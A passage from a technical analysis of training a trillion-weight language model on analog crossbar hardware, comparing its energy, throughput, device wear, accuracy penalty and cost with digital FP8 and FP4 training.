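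For each token, a tile spends 80 nanoseconds on the forward product, 80 on the backward product and 20 on the update. If every tile is always busy, the machine finishes a token every 180 nanoseconds and processes 15 trillion tokens in 31 days. At 2 watts each, the tiles draw 119 kilowatts and use about 89 megawatt-hours in that time.

A digital machine does six operations per weight and token, or 9 × 10²⁵ in total. Its energy use depends heavily on the hardware:

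| Digital hardware | Operations per joule | Energy for the run |
|---|---|---|
| Rubin site at FP8, always busy | 7 trillion | 3.6 GWh |
| Rubin site at FP8, busy 40% of the time | 2.8 trillion | 8.9 GWh |
| As efficient as the training of Grok 4 | 0.45 trillion | 56 GWh |

The last row uses a real training run. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the cost and scale of AI, estimates that xAI used 310 gigawatt-hours to train Grok 4 on Nvidia's older H100 chips. *Power & grid demand* gives Epoch's estimate of the computation, 10²⁶·⁷ operations. Both estimates rest on vague public statements by xAI.

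The middle row is the fairest comparison with new hardware, and the calculations below use it. Even its 40% of peak speed may be too high: Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, assume that Chinese developers' H800 chips reach 15 to 35% in pretraining. At 8.9 gigawatt-hours, the digital run uses 100 times as much energy as the tiles. Part of that factor comes from assuming that the digital chips are idle 60% of the time and the tiles never are.

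The analog machine's speed is less impressive. About 4,800 Rubin chips would also finish in 31 days, and a site with 40,000 of them would take less than four. One copy of the model already occupies all the tiles it can use, so adding tiles would speed up the analog machine only if they held a second copy.

### The work that stays digital

Attention is the part of a transformer that lets each token draw on other tokens in the text. The network computes a query, a key and a value vector for every token. It compares each query with the keys of the other tokens and uses the results to mix their values. A crossbar saves energy when one matrix stays in place while many vectors pass through it, but the keys and values are different for every text. A crossbar would have to write them into its devices, use them briefly and overwrite them. Wu and colleagues did this step digitally.

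By their formula for counting operations, the ratio of attention arithmetic to weight arithmetic is

$$\frac{\text{context length}}{6 \times \text{width}},$$

apart from a small term for the vocabulary. The context length is the number of tokens that the model reads at once. With 8,192 tokens, the ratio for the trillion-weight model is 1 to 18. That looks harmless, but 5 × 10²⁴ digital operations take 496 megawatt-hours, more than five times what the tiles use for everything else. (Skipping comparisons with later tokens, which a language model isn't allowed to see, would roughly halve this.) With a context of 131,072 tokens, attention takes nearly 8 gigawatt-hours on either kind of machine, and the overall saving can't exceed about twofold.

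**Supporting equipment** adds to the tiles' own power. Epoch AI estimates a whole facility's power by multiplying the power of its AI chips by 2.5, which covers networking, cooling and power distribution. The Rubin figures already include such overhead but the tile figures don't, so applying the same factor raises each tile from 2 to 5 watts. Computing the nonlinear functions with modern digital circuits adds about another watt. At 6 watts per tile, the run takes 268 megawatt-hours instead of 89, still 33 times less than the digital run before counting attention.

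**The optimizer** also needs memory. For a trillion weights, AdamW's two running averages and the digital gradient buffer hold three trillion numbers, or 12 terabytes at 32 bits each. Digital training needs about as much for the two averages and a precise copy of the weights. Crossbars therefore remove the need to fetch weights for every multiplication but hardly reduce the total memory the machine needs. The in-array method AGAD also needs three digital matrices per weight matrix, so it doesn't avoid this memory requirement.

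The weight gradient is by far the largest digital item, taking about 3 gigawatt-hours at Rubin's delivered efficiency, a third of the digital total. In-array updates would avoid this energy use, but the scaling runs did not use them.

### Keeping 60,000 tiles busy

A token must pass through the layers in order. Each transformer layer has four successive matrix products, so the model has 552 stages. If the machine processed one token at a time, each tile would be in use 1/552 of the time, and training would take 47 years.

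The remedy is a pipeline, in which each stage starts on the next token as soon as it has passed on the last one. *On the Convergence Theory of Pipeline Gradient-based Analog In-memory Training* compares two kinds. A synchronous pipeline updates the weights only after a whole batch, so it has to fill up at the start of each batch and drain at the end. With $M$ stages and $B$ separate pieces of work per batch, the stages are busy for a fraction

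$$\frac{B}{M+B-1}$$

of the time. Four stages and four pieces give 57%. If the trillion-weight model sent tokens through one by one, in batches of 491,520 as in the scaling runs, the formula would give 99.9%. If every stage instead had to wait for a complete text of 8,192 tokens, a batch would contain only 60 pieces and the stages would be busy 10% of the time.

Tokens can be sent one at a time in the forward pass because a language model uses only earlier tokens as context. The backward pass has to run from the last token to the first, since the errors on later tokens depend on the keys and values of earlier ones. The machine must therefore store every layer's inputs for a whole text before the backward pass can start. For 8,192 tokens, this takes about 190 gigabytes at one byte per number. With in-array updates, a synchronous pipeline must also hold the inputs and errors of the entire batch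 until the update, which takes roughly 27 terabytes.

An asynchronous pipeline updates each weight as soon as an error arrives. It doesn't have to fill and drain between batches or store whole batches, but the weights change between a token's forward and backward passes, so the gradient is no longer exact. The pipeline study proves that the resulting error fades faster than the main one, and its simulations show a nearly linear speedup from one to eight accelerators. The proof covers only simple stacks of layers without attention, where the delay is at most one update per remaining stage. With attention, the weights would change thousands of times between the forward and backward passes of the first token in a long text. Each change would be tiny, so this may not matter much, but simulations of up to eight accelerators are weak evidence for how a machine with hundreds of stages would perform.

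**Communication** would also use substantial power. At 90 gigabytes per second each, the 60,000 tiles exchange 5.4 petabytes per second with their surroundings. Each picojoule needed to move a bit would add 43 kilowatts, or 36% of the tiles' own power. Most of this traffic could stay within a chip if neighboring tiles held parts of the same matrix. The pipeline scales well because each stage passes vectors only to its neighbors, however many stages there are. Training a single analog copy of the model also avoids the exchange of gradients between copies that large digital clusters need after every batch.

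**Mixture-of-experts models** are less suited to crossbars than dense models are. Many of the largest language models have this design, in which each token uses only a few of many alternative blocks of weights, called experts. Suppose the trillion-weight model used 5% of its weights for each token. The digital machine would need only 5% of the arithmetic, so about 240 Rubin chips, instead of 4,800, could finish in 31 days. The analog machine would still need all 60,000 tiles, or 1,200 chips at 50 tiles per chip, because every weight needs its own devices whether or not a token uses it.

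The idle tiles need not waste much energy. Gokmen and Vlasov assumed in one of their chip designs that only the active tile draws power. But the idle tiles still cost money, and they can't easily be put to use. Different experts could process different tokens at the same time, but every token also passes through the attention layers, which accept only one every 180 nanoseconds. Keeping the experts in use would require about twenty copies of those shared layers.

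A digital cluster gives each group of chips its own copy of the weights and a share of the batch, then averages the gradients and applies the same change to every copy. The pipeline study calls this approach unrealistic for analog hardware because copying weights between arrays is resource-intensive and prone to error.

Copies of a weight drift apart even if they start out identical. Suppose two devices hold the same weight, but one takes steps 10% too large and the other takes steps 10% too small. If the training updates add up to an increase of 0.1, the first device moves by 0.11 and the second by 0.09. Their average is right, so the shared gradient produces no further change, and the two stay 0.02 apart. Asymmetry makes the mismatch worse because each device also drifts toward its own symmetric point.

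The machine could realign the copies from time to time by averaging their weights. Reading a whole tile column by column takes only about a third of a millisecond, and all tiles can be read at once. Writing the averaged weights back takes much longer because it requires write-and-verify, and the remaining errors again differ between copies.

### Device wear

Training changes the weights so often that some devices could wear out before a single run ends. IBM Research warns that switching these devices trillions of times would degrade their structure and make their computations less accurate.

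The pulse counts that Rasch and colleagues measured in a small image network give a sense of scale. They may be too low for language models, whose errors stay large. If each token caused as many pulses as one image did, 15 trillion tokens would produce:

| Device | Pulses in one run |
|---|---|
| Busiest gradient devices with AGAD | 7.5 to 60 trillion |
| Busiest weight devices with AGAD | up to 6 billion |
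| Typical weight device, digital gradients | up to about 80 million |

The last row needs a separate estimate. AdamW usually changes a weight by no more than the learning rate in each batch. In the largest scaling run, the learning rate fell from 0.0006 to 0.00006, and one pulse changed a weight in a typical layer by about 0.00012. A device received at most two or three pulses per batch on average, or about 14,000 over the run. Continuing at this rate for 15 trillion tokens would take 30 million batches and about 80 million pulses. Batches 16 times as large would cut the number of pulses to 5 million at the same learning rate. Wider layers need more pulses because their steps are finer, but large models usually train with lower learning rates, which reduce the number.

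At these counts, AGAD's gradient array would need capacitors or ECRAM instead of ReRAM, and the weight array might too. Gokmen and Vlasov point out that memory products have to endure full switches from one end of the range to the other, while training devices only have to endure small steps. On a device with 1,000 states, a trip across the range and back takes 2,000 pulses. If wear depended only on the distance traveled, 6 billion pulses would be equivalent to 3 million full cycles, which is a much easier requirement to meet. Measurements would be needed to confirm that small pulses cause so little damage.

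Replacing worn chips would also be expensive. Epoch AI puts the yearly cost of a one-gigawatt AI data center at $8.5 billion. If the computing equipment lasted only three years, the yearly cost would rise to about $13 billion. That increase is more than seven times the site's yearly electricity bill.

### Lost accuracy as extra compute

A less accurate training method can still reach the same result if it trains a larger model on more text. In the scaling runs, the analog model with 29.9 million weights would need about a third more weights and a third more text to match its digital counterpart, or 1.8 times as much computation. The factor is smaller for smaller models, at 1.6 for 16 million weights and 1.4 for 6.8 million. Extrapolating the small difference between the analog and digital exponents to a trillion weights would give a factor of about 3.3.

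That is an extrapolation from single runs over more than four orders of magnitude, and two other things make it very rough:

- In the 29.9-million-weight model, 19.3 million weights belong to the matrix that converts between words and vectors. In the trillion-weight model, a matrix with the same vocabulary would contain about 0.1% of the weights.
- The simulation placed each matrix on a single tile of unlimited size. In a real machine, six or more tiles would share each sum and round their parts separately.

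A very large model might lose less accuracy than the small ones did, because it could keep its vocabulary matrix digital while giving up almost none of the savings. In a two-layer model trained on Shakespeare, moving this matrix from digital hardware to a crossbar raised the loss by 0.09.

The greatest uncertainty is the part of the loss that no model can remove, which the published fits leave out. Suppose this floor is 1.7, and a large digital model reaches a loss of 1.9 while its analog version reaches 2.0. The analog loss is only 5% higher, a smaller gap than the one measured at 29.9 million weights. But it is 0.3 above the floor, while the digital loss is 0.2 above, a ratio of 1.5. Refitting the three published digital losses with this floor gives an exponent of about 0.33, so closing the gap would take $1.5^{1/0.33}$, or 3.4, times as many weights and nearly 12 times the computation.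 A gap that looks minor in small models could therefore take much more computation to close in large ones, unless it shrinks along with the removable part of the loss.

Tests of practical ability don't yet show whether analog training can match digital training. Wu and colleagues gave their models 22 multiple-choice and classification tasks. On ten reasoning tasks, the largest digital model averaged 39.0% and the largest analog one 37.6%, while on twelve language tasks the analog model led by 47.7% to 47.4%. Each task had at most 128 questions, and models this small do little better than guessing on many of them. The loss is a more sensitive measure, and digital training is ahead on it.

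With the 1.8-fold penalty as a provisional figure, the items so far add up as follows for the trillion-weight model with a context of 8,192 tokens:

| What the estimate includes | Analog machine | Digital machine | Saving |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tiles alone, always busy | 89 MWh | 8,930 MWh | 100× |
| Plus supporting equipment and nonlinear functions | 268 MWh | 8,930 MWh | 33× |
| Plus digital attention | 760 MWh | 9,420 MWh | 12× |
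| Plus a digital weight gradient instead of in-array updates | 3,710 MWh | 9,420 MWh | 2.5× |
| Plus 1.8 times as much computation | 6,680 MWh | 9,420 MWh | 1.4× |

The table leaves out idle tiles, multiple copies of the model and the replacement of worn devices, and it assumes converters at least as efficient as those in the 2016 design. Computing the gradient digitally reduces the saving most. If in-array updates worked for transformers with nearly symmetric devices and no loss of accuracy, the saving would stay at about twelvefold.

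### Electricity in the whole bill

Even a twelvefold energy saving would lower the total cost only modestly, because electricity is cheap compared with the chips that use it. At 8.34 cents per kilowatt-hour, the average US industrial price that Epoch uses, the 8.9 gigawatt-hours of the trillion-weight digital run cost about $0.75 million. If the digital hardware were only as efficient as it was for Grok 4, the electricity would cost about $4.6 million.

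Several of Epoch's estimates give electricity a similar share:

- Epoch's model of a one-gigawatt data center assumes that its equipment draws 71% of its maximum power on average and that cooling and power losses add 14%. At 8.34 cents, electricity then costs about $590 million a year, or 7% of the total. Epoch AI attributes 60% to the servers.
- Training Grok 4 cost an estimated $490 million. At 8 to 20 cents per kilowatt-hour, its electricity accounts for 5 to 13%.
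- Cottier, Rahman and colleagues (2024), in *How much does it cost to train frontier AI models?*, also count salaries and the experiments that come before the final run. For four older models, including GPT-4, they attribute 47–67% of the cost to hardware, 29–49% to research staff and 2–6% to energy.

Electricity makes up an even smaller share of a whole company's spending. Epoch AI estimates that Anthropic spent $9.7 billion in 2025, including $4.1 billion on computing for research and training. If 7% of that $4.1 billion paid for electricity, the electricity accounted for about 3% of the company's spending. Denain and Wu find that the final training runs of released models use only 10 to 23% of research computing at OpenAI, MiniMax and Z.ai, and that experiments and other research work use most of the rest. A chip suited only to long, stable production runs would therefore miss most of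 the market. Experiments constantly change a model's shape, and each change requires mapping and writing the weights to the crossbar again.

Electricity is 7% of a data center's total cost and servers are 60%, so even if analog servers used no electricity, they could cost at most 12% more for the same amount of work before the advantage was gone. Lower power would also allow a smaller building, with less cooling and fewer substations. Epoch's totals imply that the facility accounts for roughly a fifth of the yearly cost. If that disappeared as well, the servers could cost nearly 50% more. These savings would be worth more where a grid connection is hard to get, but they are still smaller than the cost of the servers.

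Speed and chip area affect the total cost more directly. Servers cost the same per day whether they work fast or slowly. If an analog server cost as much as a digital one but took twice as long to do the same job, the server cost would double and the total would rise by 60%, an increase of more than eight times the entire electricity bill.

For the dense trillion-weight model, this comparison could favor crossbars. In the ideal case, about 1,200 analog chips with 50 tiles each do the work of 4,800 Rubin chips. If an analog chip cost about as much to make as a Rubin chip, the savings on chips would be worth far more than the savings on electricity. But if the weight gradient is computed digitally, the machine also needs about 1,600 Rubin chips to keep up with the tiles, for a total of 2,800 chips. The 1.8-fold accuracy penalty raises this to the equivalent of about 5,000, slightly more than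 the digital machine uses. For the mixture-of-experts model, the 1,200 analog chips would replace only 240 digital ones. Spreading each weight over eight coarse tiles would multiply the number of analog chips by eight in every case.

### Digital training with 4-bit numbers

FP4 arithmetic, which has twice the peak efficiency of FP8 on Rubin, can train a sizable language model. NVIDIA's *Pretraining Large Language Models with NVFP4* (2025) describes a model with 12 billion weights trained on 10 trillion tokens, with most of the matrix products done in 4-bit numbers. The model scored 62.6% on a demanding knowledge test, the same as a version trained at FP8. The FP4 model had about 100 times as many weights as the largest simulated analog model and was trained on about 4,000 times as many tokens.

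Keeping training accurate at 4 bits requires some of the same precautions as on a crossbar. Each small group of numbers gets its own scale factor, the rounding is partly random so that errors average out, and the most sensitive layers stay at higher precision. Unlike analog errors, digital errors are the same on every chip, so copies of the model stay identical and engineers can reproduce a problem and fix it in software.

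FP4 also speeds up the weight gradient, so digital-gradient training on crossbars benefits too. If both machines used FP4 for everything but attention, the digital run would take about 5 gigawatt-hours and the analog one about 4, including the accuracy penalty. The saving would shrink from 1.4-fold to 1.2-fold.

Epoch AI's *AI energy use* estimates that AI hardware becomes roughly 40% more energy-efficient each year. At that rate, a 1.4-fold saving equals one year of digital progress, and a twelvefold saving equals about seven. Over the five to ten years that Marinella and colleagues allowed for developing an analog accelerator, digital hardware would become 5 to 29 times more efficient. Only in-array updates could save enough energy to keep an advantage after that long, and they are also the part of analog training with the least evidence at scale. IBM Research, which has worked on them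 longer than almost anyone, says analog computing is still in its early days and estimates that its algorithms address about half of the material problems in training.
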